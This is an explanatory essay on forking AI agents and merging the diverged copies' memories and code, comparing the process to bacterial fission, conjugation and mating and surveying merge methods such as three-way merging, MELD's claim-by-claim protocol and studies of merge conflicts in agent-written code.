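# Merging diverged copies of an AI agent: fusion, gene transfer or sex?

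## What it means to fork an agent and merge the copies

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task over many steps by running tools and feeding the results back to the model. Many agents also keep a memory that lasts from one session to the next. All of this is stored in files, so whoever runs an agent can copy it. Forking an agent means making a copy that continues separately from then on. Merging means combining what two or more forks have since accumulated into one agent.

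Forking an agent resembles the division of a bacterium, in which one individual becomes two and each inherits everything. Merging has no such obvious counterpart. It could resemble separate trees grafting together into one trunk, bacteria passing DNA to their neighbors, or animals mating, and these processes affect ancestry in quite different ways. Which one a merge resembles depends on what the fork copied and which agents remain after the merge.

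### What an agent consists of

The language model at the center of an agent takes in text and produces text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents acquire capabilities, describes the model as "stateless and stochastic", meaning that it retains nothing between calls and samples a fresh answer on each one. Any lasting memory has to be stored outside the model, and the caller has to put it back into the prompt.

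It comes from the software around the model, which developers call the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents. They define an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything else: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the tools, the permission checks, and the code that selects what goes into the prompt. The harnesses they examined range from about 100 lines to around a million. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from Anthropic's documentation, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

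Barbaste and colleagues count memory as one part of the harness. For merging, it helps to treat memory separately from the harness code, because memory grows as a by-product of ordinary work, while the code changes only when somebody (sometimes the agent) edits it. Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, describes one such memory in its *MemFS* documentation. It is a folder of text files under git, which software developers use to track versions of code. Some files, such as the agent's persona and durable facts about a project, enter the prompt at every turn, and the agent opens others only when they are relevant. A separate folder holds skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs.

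The memory and the harness together make up the agent state, which is everything that distinguishes one running agent from another. If someone has fine-tuned the model for one agent, its altered weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are also part of the state. Otherwise, the forks call the same model and differ only in text and code.

### What a fork copies

How much of the state a fork receives depends on the software. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon in which an agent is a name plus a set of git branches. The branches hold a log of every turn, the agent's mail, its work, and its own copy of a persona, which is three text files with instructions, a personality and lasting memories. A fork can start from any point in another agent's log. It receives the transcript up to that point and the persona branch, but its permissions cannot exceed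 those of its source.

Not every "fork" command produces copies that can drift apart. In November 2025 the developer cpfiffer (2025) drafted one for Letta's coding agent that copies the model choice, tools, memory and settings. By default, however, the parent and copy keep using the same memory, and each sees the other's changes to it. The copy gets its own memory only with the "isolated" option. Agents that share one memory have nothing in it to reconcile later, so the problem of merging arises only for isolated copies.

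An agent at work also has programs running and often a live connection to a database, and a fork that leaves these out can break. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that tries out alternative database layouts from a Python session. Copying only the database leaves the Python process with outdated information about it, while copying only the Python process lets one branch's experiments affect the other.

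The state two forks shared when they split is their base, and it is worth saving. Suppose fork A has a note that fork B lacks. Either A wrote the note after the split or B deleted it, and the forks' current states may not show which. If the saved base contains the note, B deleted it; otherwise, A wrote it.

### How the copies diverge

Forks diverge even when nobody gives them different work. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen copies of a coding agent on thirteen copies of a simulated island, with identical starting files and no assigned task, and left each alone for 30 hours. Every hour the researchers reset the island and the model's session, so only the agent's own files carried over. Eight agents ended with notes on how they climbed the island's highest point. Twelve recorded a technique for jumping onto platforms. The thirteenth never set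 foot on a platform and spent most of its run laying out pictures on the ground with blocks.

The model's weights had not changed, so the differences in what the agents could later do had to lie in the files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by editing them. They erased every mention in one agent's notes of a trick for producing extra blocks by throwing a rock. The average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Another agent's notes falsely stated that placing blocks does not stack them reliably. After the researchers removed that statement, the agent's tallest tower was taller than before.

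A single entry can thus carry a single ability or handicap, which makes it reasonable to think about merging entry by entry. But an entry's value can also depend on what else is in the agent's notes. When the researchers erased a throwing technique from a third agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the high point, yet it got more objects there in total, apparently because it fell back on a slower and more reliable method.

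In ordinary use the copies also meet different people and problems. ClawSouls' *Agent Identity Fork*, a summary of a paper by Tom Lee, gives the hypothetical example of one persona running on a laptop, a phone and a home server. After a month, one copy writes like an academic and another troubleshoots like an engineer. Lee calls a fork symmetric if no copy counts as the original and asymmetric if the owner names one as primary. He considers the label "primary" arbitrary because no property of the copy supports it.

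### A running example

An owner might fork an agent that helps maintain a software project, give fork A a week of security work and fork B a week of writing, and then want one agent again.

| Part of the state | Base | Fork A | Fork B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the project's database | SQLite | Postgres, after a move on March 8 | SQLite, confirmed on March 9 |
| Skill: checking code for security holes | absent | present | absent |
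| Skill: writing release notes | absent | absent | present |
| Harness file that loads notes when a session starts | loads the 20 newest | loads the 50 newest | loads the 20 newest about the current project |

The database dispute comes from *The Agent Merge Problem (And How to Solve It)* (2026), a blog post that proposes a procedure for merging forks, but the skills and the harness file are invented.

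A merged agent could have both skills. The harness edits might also be compatible (load the 50 newest notes about the current project), depending on why each fork made its change. If the forks shared one database, at least one of the database notes is wrong or out of date. But if each fork had its own copy, A may have moved its copy to Postgres while B's stayed on SQLite, and each note was true of the copy its author was using. The merged agent would then need to know which copy it will work on, and neither note includes that.

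### Forking as fission

In binary fission a cell divides into two cells that each have a full set of its genes. Most life on the planet multiplies by this or some similar process, as Babcock (2020), in *Asexual Organisms, Identity and Vertical Gene Transfer*, points out. A fork follows the same pattern of inheritance. It has one parent, it receives the parent's state as a whole, and no other agent contributes anything. (Whether the original survives the split as one of the two is a separate puzzle, which bears on how one counts generations.)

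Biologists call inheritance from parent to offspring vertical. A line of ancestors and descendants is a lineage, and when every member has only one parent, the lineages form a tree. Inheritance is horizontal when the material comes from an individual other than a parent. Bacteria often acquire genes this way on plasmids, which are small DNA molecules separate from the chromosome. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) likens a plasmid to a tool that an agent loads from a registry mid-task. If fork A copied the release-notes skill from fork B, that would also be horizontal inheritance.

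Two more terms, locus and variant, come from genetics. A locus is a place in the inherited material, and its variants (geneticists say alleles) are the alternatives that can occupy it. Variants at one locus are rivals in a way that genes at different loci are not, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) traces to the biologist Richard Dawkins. In the example, the database note is a locus with two rival variants, and the release-notes skill is a locus whose variants are "present" and "absent". The analogy is loose because chromosomes keep their genes in a fairly stable order, whereas two forks can record the same fact in different words and files. Somebody therefore has to decide which entries occupy the same locus before a merge can begin.

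Without sex, all the loci are inherited together. The geneticist R. A. Fisher even treated the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single gene. Every fork of A likewise starts with the Postgres note, the security skill and the 50-note loader together. Without merging, an agent with both skills can arise only if one lineage develops the other's skill independently. Merging can also produce such an agent through recombination, which makes new combinations of variants that arose in separate lineages.

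Unlike a dividing cell, a fork passes on what its parent learned. An agent's notes go straight to its copies, so *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls agents "Lamarckian machines", after the pre-Darwinian theory that organisms inherit acquired traits. This kind of inheritance can speed up adaptation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model asexual lineages after a change in their environment. If inherited behavior is fixed, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when few individuals are well adapted at the start. If individuals can also pass on what they learn, the time no longer depends on how rare those individuals were. But forking still resembles fission in the respect that matters for merging, because inherited memories pass to descendants "without recombination or dilution", as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes. The paper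 warns that private information about users therefore accumulates over generations.

The other difference is physical. In *The split-body problem*, Babcock favors the philosopher James Griesemer's account of reproduction, which requires that some material part of the offspring was once part of the parent and that the offspring can develop the capacity to reproduce. A fork, like a photocopy, fails the material requirement because copying a file moves no matter from the old agent to the new one. On Griesemer's account, forking is therefore production, not reproduction. This is a fair objection to calling a fork an offspring in the full biological sense, but it does not affect the pattern of inheritance, which depends only on which state came from which agent.

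### Four ways a merge can end

Merges differ in which agents exist afterwards. The classification below matches each outcome to a biological counterpart, an analogy that is not standard usage among developers.

Sometimes two agents become one, as when two cells or colonies fuse. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a temporary version of this. Several subagents each study a slice of past conversations in their own working copy of the memory, and git then combines the results into the main copy. In the running example, the owner would end up with a single agent in place of A and B.

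Alternatively, one agent can take something from a donor without changing the donor, as when A gets the release-notes skill from B. In bacterial conjugation, DNA similarly passes one way, from a donor cell to a recipient that it touches. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system that lets an agent reuse experience gathered for other users. Sharing helped most where the agent's own memory held nothing relevant, but larger pools of shared memory did not necessarily improve results. L3M has a slower channel under human control. A person can publish one agent's improvements to the shared persona, and other agents can pull them from there. Only the three persona files are shared this way, not the programs that an agent has written for itself.

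Two agents can also exchange material and both go on. A receives the writing skill, B receives the security skill, and there are still two agents. The biological counterpart is conjugation in ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, which is a different process from bacterial conjugation. As *Gamete signalling underlies the evolution of mating types and their number* explains, many ciliates pair up without fusing, swap nuclei through a bridge between the cells, and separate. The exchange adds no cells to the population. Ciliates multiply by fission, which is the normal mode of reproduction in the ciliate *Tetrahymena* and is only occasionally interrupted by conjugation, according to *Selfing mutants link Ku proteins to mating type determination in Tetrahymena*. Agents that multiplied by forking and occasionally exchanged material would follow a similar pattern.

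Finally, a merge can make a third agent while both parents remain, as in mating. The procedure in *The Agent Merge Problem* builds a merged agent and keeps the branches of both forks in the archive. Whether this amounts to mating or fusion depends on what the owner does next, a choice that doesn't exist when cells fuse. If the owner never runs A and B again, two agents have in effect become one, but if the owner restarts them, they are living parents with an offspring.

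Merging raises two questions. The first is how it changes lines of descent. An agent made from A and B has two parents, so its ancestry doesn't fit a tree in which each agent has only one. The second is whether a population of agents that reproduces by copying becomes sexual once its members merge. Merging can combine skills that arose in separate lineages, as sex combines genes, but whether that makes the population sexual depends on what counts as sex, how often agents merge, and which agents merge with each other.

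## How the memories of two forks are reconciled

The effect of a merge on ancestry, or on a whole population, depends on what the merge takes from each fork. Most existing methods for merging memories adapt software development tools for combining two edited copies of the same files.

### Three-way merging

Programmers usually reconcile edited copies with a three-way merge, which compares each copy with the version both started from. For forked agents, that version is the memory they shared when they forked. If neither fork changed an entry, the merge keeps it. If only one fork added, changed or deleted an entry, the merge accepts that fork's version. If both forks changed it in different ways, the merge reports a conflict, which has to be resolved some other way.

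In the running example, only fork A has a skill for checking code, and the base has none, so the merge treats the skill as A's addition and accepts it. It accepts B's skill for writing release notes for the same reason. Both forks edited the line of the harness file that sets which notes to load, so that line is a conflict. The database note is also a conflict, because A changed it from SQLite to Postgres, while B added that it had confirmed SQLite on March 9.

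That last conflict appears only because B wrote down its confirmation. Suppose B had checked the database on March 9, found SQLite and left the note alone. B's note would still match the base, so a three-way merge would take Postgres as the only change and accept it without a warning. The method treats an unchanged entry as providing no new information. That is usually fine for code, but an agent may rely on a fact every day and find it correct each time without ever editing the note.

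The method also needs the base, which many agents no longer have. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMem* that once a memory system overwrites or merges an entry, the earlier state is often gone. Their system saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every write so that users can undo bad updates. A snapshot from the moment of forking would serve equally well as a base.

### Why comparing lines fails for memory

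Git compares text line by line, which works better for code than for notes in ordinary language. *The Agent Merge Problem* illustrates three-way merging with a base that reads "I like coffee", one fork that adds "and tea", and another that changes "like" to "love". The merged version is "I love coffee and tea". Git would instead report a conflict, because both forks edited the same line. Combining the two edits requires a tool that can work with the meaning of the words, such as a language model.

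A merge that wrongly goes through without a conflict is worse than an unnecessary conflict, which only takes somebody a minute to resolve. If one fork notes that it "learned Python" and the other that it "knows Python", a line-by-line merge keeps both as separate entries. Contradictions can get through in the same way. *When Two Branches Remember Differently*, an essay by the developer of the git-like memory tool Memoir, gives an example in which one branch stores "vim" as the preferred editor for Python and another stores "emacs" under a general heading for tools. The merge accepts both because their paths differ, and the agent's choice of editor then depends on which entry it retrieves first. (The entries might be compatible, if the user wants vim for Python and emacs for everything else.) Memoir detects two different values at the same path, but its developer calls contradictions across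 paths "the single biggest gap" in its merging.

The way a tool arranges its files can make such silence more likely. Another memory tool, documented in Fluree's *Team workflows*, sorts entries by branch, so additions from two branches go into different parts of the file and almost never conflict. A clean merge is therefore no evidence that the entries agree. Letta gives its agents a "defragmentation" skill that splits large memory files, combines duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 files. If only one fork runs it after they diverge, the same fact may end up in different files.

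In genetic terms, a line-by-line merge uses a position in a file as the locus, which is often the wrong choice for memory. Matching memories by their wording can also fail. *The Agent Merge Problem* notes that "the project" may mean different things to two forks, so identical sentences can be about different facts. It also gives the example of a person who loved spicy food in 2025 and prefers mild food now, where two notes that seem to conflict are both true for their own dates.

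### Union, intersection and selective merging

Once somebody has matched up the entries, the merge still needs a rule for which ones to keep. A union merge keeps every entry from both forks, contradictions included. An intersection merge keeps only what both forks have. A selective merge chooses between the forks' versions, entry by entry. Applied to the running example, with two older notes added, they give different agents:

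| Entry | Union | Intersection | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database note | both versions | neither version | one version, or a flag for review |
| Skill: checking code for security holes | kept | lost | kept |
| Skill: writing release notes | kept | lost | kept |
| Old note that neither fork changed | kept | kept | kept |
| Old note that A deleted and B kept | back again | gone | gone, if the merge uses the base |

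A union merge seems safest because no text disappears. But it undoes deletions, and the merged agent has to cope with the contradictions later. It also lengthens the memory, which matters because an agent usually loads only a few entries at a time. (In a population that merges often, the same rule lets a single entry spread from agent to agent.)

Intersection removes everything that only one fork learned, and the owner presumably forked the agent to learn those things. None of the tools described here merges this way. Intersection could be useful as a check, since an entry that two forks wrote independently is better supported than an entry from one. However, forks that call the same model may make the same mistakes.

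Selective merging loses whatever it rejects, so the selection rule matters. The simplest rule is last-writer-wins, under which the most recent write replaces earlier ones. GitHub's *Repo Memory*, which stores agents' notes on git branches, works this way. If two runs change the memory at once, the later one reapplies its edits on top of the other's ("your changes win", in the documentation's words). B's SQLite note would therefore replace A's Postgres note because B saved it later.

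ClawSouls' *Swarm Memory* uses a different rule for each type of file. It keeps the main branch's persona, combines the memories, and takes the newest skills. To combine memories, it performs what it calls a "union", which splits the memory files at their headings, keeps every section from the main branch, and adds sections from the agent's branch whose headings are new. On this description, the union is incomplete, because if both versions have a section headed "Database", only the main branch's text is kept. An optional mode gives a language model the agent's persona and both versions of any conflicting files, but not the base version, so the model can't directly distinguish an addition on one side from a deletion on the other.

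A language model can at least recognize that two sentences mean the same thing, but it also rewrites them, which can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that repeatedly compressed their experience into a text memory, in four existing test environments and one built for the purpose. Their performance improved briefly or leveled off and then declined, in some cases below that of the same agents with no memory. The models had grouped experiences that had little in common, and updates about one task had overwritten what the memory held on another. These agents were not merging forks, but forking and merging an agent every week would repeatedly rewrite its memory in much the same way.

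*MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a different system from the Memoir tool, tries to limit the damage. Its prompt tells the model to keep both sides of a conflict, along with any dates or conditions, without choosing between them. The system replaces the original entries only if the new text passes three checks. At least 60% of the votes from a panel of automated judges must rate it as lossless, it must keep at least 45% of the originals' content words, and it must be at most 90% as long as the originals combined.

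### A protocol for an agent's files

*The Agent Merge Problem*, published on March 9, 2026, on the blog of an AI agent called Cheenu, combines several of these rules into one procedure. It sorts the agent's files by purpose.

The persona file gets the most cautious treatment. If only one fork changed it, the merge takes that version, and if both did, a person has to review it. For the long-term memory file, a language model receives the base version and each fork's changes. It can combine two conflicting entries, choose one, or flag the pair for a person. The merge keeps all the daily logs and labels each with the fork that wrote it, because both forks had those experiences. A language model then checks the result for contradictions and compares it with the persona file, and a person approves the merge.

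It makes sense to treat logs and facts differently, because "On March 8, I found the project running on Postgres" remains true whatever happens later, but "the project uses Postgres" may not. The protocol is less clear about contradictions. Under its prompt, the model should resolve them by recency and context, which could favor B's SQLite note from March 9 over A's Postgres note from March 8. Yet the post's discussion of this same pair leaves the decision to a person, because A might have planned a migration that B didn't know about.

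How much human attention a merge gets also depends partly on the time since the fork. Merges are automatic after one to three days, use a language model's help after four to seven, and go to human review after that. Elapsed time is a rough measure of divergence. The copies that Cloos and colleagues studied had already diverged after 30 hours. Memoir's developer reports that picking through entries by hand works for five memories but not for the two hundred that a week-long branch can produce.

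All of this was a design, and the post announced a test of it. The agent would fork on March 10, spend two days on security research in one copy and writing in the other, and merge on March 12. There is no sign that the test took place. The blog's index from mid-April lists four later posts, the last from March 23, but they are about other subjects, such as a notation for how agents think.

### Git Context Controller

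Merging has been properly tested on a smaller scale, within a single task. In *Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can open a branch to try another approach to a problem. Each branch has a detailed log of the agent's observations, thoughts and actions, a running summary, and a description of its latest progress. All branches share one project roadmap.

When a branch reaches a conclusion, the agent can call a command named MERGE. The controller first retrieves the branch's history and the reasons for opening it. If S is a branch's summary, D its latest description and H its log, the command then computes

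(S, D)merged = F((S, D)main, (S, D)branch)

Hmerged = Hmain ∪ Hbranch

where F is a synthesis that writes one account out of two. The controller also updates the roadmap and labels each log entry with the branch it came from. So this is a union merge for the logs and something closer to a selective merge for the summaries, the same division that the March protocol makes between experiences and facts. F has no separate input for the base, and Wu and colleagues give no rule for contradictions between the branches.

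On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the agent running Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 67.2% without any of the added structure and 77.8% with everything except branching and merging. Adding those two raised the figure to 80.2%, or about 12 more bugs. The test added branching and merging together, so some of the gain may come from trying a second approach rather than from merging. It also didn't compare different ways of merging. The branches were short-lived lines of work on one bug, a much easier case than two agents that have spent a week apart.

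### Merging one claim at a time: MELD

*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, August 2026) presents the most detailed method so far, a protocol for agents that keep separate memories and send each other individual claims. The receiving agent uses three signals to compare each incoming claim with what is already in its memory.

The first signal is a key, a short fingerprint computed from the claim's standardized text and its scope, such as the jurisdiction where a rule applies. Two keys match only if both text and scope are the same. This check takes little compute, but agents that write their notes independently rarely choose identical words. The second signal is similarity, for which a small model converts each claim into a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close the claims are, with 1 for identical text. The third signal comes from another small model,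 trained on pairs of sentences, which predicts whether one claim contradicts the other.

The procedure goes through the following outcomes from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies:

| Outcome | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The incoming claim is stale or no longer active | The memory does not change |
| Insert | No stored claim has the same key or a similarity of at least 0.12 | The claim goes in as new |
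| Conflict | The closest stored claim contradicts it | Both stay, with a link that marks the contradiction |
| Merge | The keys match, or similarity is at least 0.90, and the contexts are compatible | One version stays active, and a reworded duplicate stays on file as retired |
| Relate | Anything else | Both stay, with a link that marks them as related |

A merge based on similarity also requires the sender to have at least as much authority as the owner of the stored claim. Otherwise, a low-authority agent could retire or absorb entries in an official record.

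Lovén and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a European agent whose memory contains the rule "Customer data must be retained for seven years". When a colleague sends a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.93, the agent merges it with the stored rule. The same paraphrase then arrives from the company's American branch, but there the rule applies in another jurisdiction, so the agent stores it as related instead of merging it. A European team then sends a claim that customer data must be deleted after two years. Its similarity is 0.86 and it contradicts the stored rule, so the agent records a conflict.

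The contradiction check has to come before the merge check because contradictory sentences often use nearly the same words. "The project uses SQLite" and "the project uses Postgres" differ by one word, and a merge based on similarity alone might well treat them as duplicates.

MELD keeps contradictory claims because comparing two sentences can't establish which of them is true. Sometimes both are true in different contexts, as the two database notes would be if each fork had its own copy of the database. A conflict link preserves both notes and their contexts so that someone can work out later which are true, whereas keeping only one note would destroy the evidence. Lovén and colleagues suggest settling conflicts by authority, then recency, then amount of evidence, but the protocol doesn't apply this order automatically.

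MELD also works without a base. A merge needs a base mainly to recognize deletions, and agents in MELD never delete anything. To withdraw a claim, an agent publishes a notice that changes the claim's status, and the other agents receive it like any other message.

### How well MELD merges

Lovén and colleagues first tested whether merging makes facts harder to find. They took 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and divided the paragraphs among three agents so that some content overlapped but was worded differently. They then merged the three memories and counted how many of the needed facts appeared in the first five entries retrieved. The share was 63.0% for the merged memory, 61.9% for a single central memory and 59.5% for a plain union. The difference between the merged and central memories was small enough to count as a tie under a margin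 they had set beforehand, but the plain union did significantly worse than the merged memory.

Union did worse because paraphrases of the same fact took up several of the five places. The difference disappeared in a follow-up test with twenty places. In a smaller test on long chat histories, the merged memory was slightly ahead of union with five places and slightly behind with twenty. So how much keeping everything hurts retrieval depends on how much the agent can read at once. These results are for retrieval only; when language models answered from the merged memory, they were about as accurate as when they answered from the central one.

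The most dangerous error in merging is to combine two different facts into one. To measure how often this happens, Lovén and colleagues wrote 104 pairs of claims, 26 that were paraphrases and should merge and 78 that should stay separate. The procedure wrongly merged one of the 78 (1.3%), compared with seven when the contradiction check was removed. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and the researchers had tuned the thresholds on similar sentences. The procedure also failed to merge 23% of the paraphrases, but this is less harmful because it only leaves duplicates.

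The check also raises a fair number of false alarms, which somebody has to read. Lovén and colleagues at first looked for contradictions only among very similar claims and found 23% of them. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.12 raised that to 96%, but about a quarter of the conflicts then reported in the test were false. In a sample of more natural text, the check caught all eight contradictions, though most of its alarms were false.

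The remaining test concerned agents that lose contact for a while. MELD handles this with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies end up identical if they receive the same updates, regardless of the order in which the updates arrive or how often they repeat. Adding items to a set has this property, because A ∪ B is the same as B ∪ A and adding an item twice changes nothing. *The Agent Merge Problem* rejected CRDTs for entire memories because most memories aren't simple sets. MELD uses one only for the status of claims.

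In MELD, a claim can be active, deprecated, overruled or revoked, in order of increasing severity. Each agent keeps every status notice it receives, and the most severe one determines the claim's status, excluding any that are unauthorized or outdated. If two agents lose contact and one deprecates a claim while the other overrules it, both will treat it as overruled once they exchange notices. Under last-writer-wins, each would adopt whichever notice reached it last, so they might continue to disagree. In 30 trials on three separate machines, agents using MELD's method agreed again every time after contact resumed, while those using last-writer-wins did so in 11.

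The mathematics guarantees that result, so the trials mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. The agents can still agree on something false, because if one with enough authority overrules a true claim, all the others will accept the mistake. The protocol also doesn't protect against a dishonest participant, since any agent with a valid key can publish false claims.

### Why the order of arrival matters

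The CRDT covers the status of claims but not the decisions about which claims to merge, which depend on what the receiver already has. Suppose note Y is similar enough to notes X and Z to merge with either (0.92), but X and Z are not similar enough to merge with each other (0.85). If Y arrives first, X and Z both merge into it, leaving one active note. If X arrives first, Y merges into X and retires. Retired notes are excluded from comparisons, so Z is compared only with X and does not merge. The same three messages then leave two active notes.

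Lovén and colleagues measured how often this happens. They delivered 16 claims to an empty memory in 200 random orders, and 177 of those orders produced a combination of entries and links that no other order produced. The entries an agent would retrieve changed too, for every question they tried. Even their own example about customer data came out as described in only 91 of 200 orders. When the American version arrives before the European paraphrase, it matches the paraphrase word for word and so becomes the closest candidate. The jurisdictions differ, and the paraphrase ends up as related instead of merging with the European rule. (The paper also describes a fallback to the next suitable candidate, which ought to catch this case. Its account of the order test doesn't mention the fallback, so the test may have used an earlier version.)

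Merging fork A into fork B gives the same entries as merging B into A if the merge is a pure union, but with a procedure like MELD's, the direction can change the resulting agent, even if both forks contribute everything they have.

One way to reconcile the forks' memories is to merge them in a set order. In *RSIAgent* (2026), several copies of an agent start from the same snapshot of memory and work in parallel without seeing each other's results. They then update the shared memory one at a time, in an order that a planning agent sets, and each checks its lessons against everything that earlier copies have added. This produces a single memory and avoids simultaneous edits, but a different order might have produced a different memory.

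### Whether merged memory makes an agent better

Everything so far concerns whether a merge preserves entries and detects contradictions. Hardly anyone has tested whether the merged agent does better work than either fork alone, which an owner would also want to know.

Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan came close to reconciling the memories of two forks in *GitOfThoughts* (June 2026). They stored agents' lessons in git and had two processes collect lessons on separate subjects. The two sets merged without conflicts, as they should. The researchers then planted five contradictory lessons, and git reported all five as conflicts. Joining the files end to end kept all five contradictions with no warning.

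Git detected contradictory lessons only because each topic had its own file. When the researchers instead named each file by a hash of its contents, two contradictory lessons went into different files, and Git merged them without reporting a conflict. The vim and emacs example has the same problem. Git can detect conflicting memories only if someone has already arranged for them to be stored in the same place. The lessons were also placeholders, so the trial tested the merging mechanism but not the agents.

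In the same paper, Shekar and colleagues tested whether stored lessons help at all by comparing agents with no memory to agents with one of four kinds of memory (a text file, a vector database, a graph or git) on difficult science and mathematics questions. On 500 mathematics problems, the agent without memory got 66.6% right and those with memory got between 65.8% and 68.2%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Git had a 15-point advantage on an initial 40 science questions, but this shrank to one point when they repeated the experiment with 98.

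Memory did help when the agent had already stored nearly the same problem, with a similarity of about 0.85 or more. Accuracy then rose by 12 to 13.5 points for a small model and by 22.5 to 28.5 points for one over four times as large. A stored example that used the same method with different numbers helped neither model. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving answers, not learning methods.

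That seems to conflict with the result from Cloos and colleagues, whose agent built a third as many towers after losing its notes on one trick. The difference may be that their agents returned to the same island every hour, so the notes described a situation the agent was about to meet again. If so, the merged agent in the running example will benefit from A's security notes mainly when it checks similar code for similar holes. However, Shekar and colleagues ran the similarity test on two models far weaker than today's best, and they tested short lessons and worked examples, not full records of past work. Stronger models may benefit more from a related example.

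They also planned the missing experiment. Two agents would learn about different subjects, and the test would compare a merged memory with each agent's own memory and with a plain concatenation of the two, using questions from both subjects. They expected little or no gain in accuracy. No results seem to have appeared since.

More recent work on shared memory gives more encouraging, though indirect, evidence. *Who Remembers What?* (November 2026) tested a memory shared by several agents and users, with entries sorted by whom they concern. On datasets that the receiving agent had never worked on, where only other agents' experience could help, three of the four versions of the sorted memory raised scores by 6.9 to 8.6 points. Putting everything into one common pool raised them by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* found that consolidating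 each user's experience before adding it to the common pool made the pool smaller and improved the agents' performance. An owner could likewise tidy each fork's notes before merging them, although neither paper tested forks of a single agent.

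## How code is merged and shared between branches

If two forks have edited their harnesses or worked on the same software project, the combined program has to run, and one mismatched function name can stop it. A memory that contains a contradiction still works, because the model can read both notes and weigh them.

Developers use the word "merging" for three practices that produce quite different agents. A merge can combine both branches' edits in one program, or it can keep the branch that succeeded and delete the others. In the third practice, a branch reads a record of what other branches learned and then rewrites its own code.

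### Conflicts in the text

Git reports a conflict when two forks edit the same line, as A and B did with the harness file in the running example. It also reports one when one fork edits a file that the other deleted, or when both create a file with the same name but different contents.

Coding agents run into such conflicts often. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied pull requests, which are proposed edits that await a maintainer's approval. They chose pairs that agents had open in the same project at the same time and replayed the merge of one with the other. The text conflicted in 19.8% of 601 pairs from the same agent product and in 41.7% of 115 pairs from two different products. Forks of one agent are more like the same-product pairs. (The two sets of pairs came from different projects, so the gap between the rates may say as much about the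 projects as about the agents.)

Larger edits conflict more often. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the main version of each project and found conflicts in 27.67%. They left out pull requests that maintainers had already merged, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower. About 10% conflicted in a group with a median of two changed lines, compared with nearly 30% in a group with a median of 25. An owner who waits a month before merging two harnesses should therefore expect more conflicts than one who merges every week.

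### Conflicts in the meaning

Git compares text, so it can't detect when two edits conflict in how a program should behave. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up with a cache, a temporary store of recently read prices, and changes the update function to clear the stored price whenever the real one changes. Another agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

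Each version works on its own, and git merges them without a conflict. But if the merged program reads a price of 100 and then lowers it to 80 with the new bulk function, the next read still returns 100 because that function doesn't clear the cache.

Some mismatches show up sooner. If one branch adds a required argument to a function and the other still calls the function the old way, the merged program may not compile. Xu and colleagues call this a build conflict and reserve the term "semantic conflict" for code that compiles but behaves wrongly.

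Better text merging doesn't help with either kind. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes agents that edit shared code through a CRDT, the type of data structure that MELD uses for the status of claims. The CRDT merges every edit without failing, but the resulting code can declare the same variable twice or refer to something that no longer exists.

To count conflicts in meaning, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each patch (a set of edits) alone and on the two combined. If F(A) and F(B) are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F(AB) is the set that fails with both, the count is

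Δ = |F(AB) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

which is the number of tests that fail only in combination. It matters that the tests are the same each time. At first the researchers had tested each patch only on its own task. If B's patch broke one of A's tests all by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict.

With the tests corrected, only one of 834 runs had a conflict in meaning when agents worked on 417 pairs of real, reviewed changes to the web framework Django, solving the two tasks in each pair separately from the same starting code. Conflicts were far more common in tasks designed to cause them. In these, one patch renamed a Django function, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. Of 108 such runs, 105 failed after a clean merge. With a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 succeeded.

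Neither figure is a good estimate for forks. The real changes had been through development and review, which may have removed clashes before the researchers collected the changes, and the other tasks were designed to contain a clash. Two forks that edit the same harness for weeks have no reviewer, so their clash rate is probably above one in 834, but how far above is unknown.

### When two agents' work has to fit together

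Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents the same starting code and one request each. They counted the final program as a success only if it satisfied both requests.

Some of the tasks are "contradictory", meaning the two requests call for different changes to the same code. One developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization and another might want it in descending order, so both agents replace the same line. A single line could do both, but neither agent has instructions to do both. Other tasks are "complementary" and need a shared interface. If one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, the two pieces of code won't work together.

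With Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks, the success rates were:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent finishes, then the other continues from its code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work in parallel, then a merge | 16% | 57% |

Six combinations of agent software and open-weight models showed the same drop. The researchers discarded any contradictory task in which git could merge two correct solutions into a working program, so these figures measure how well agents perform when edits are incompatible, not how often this happens.

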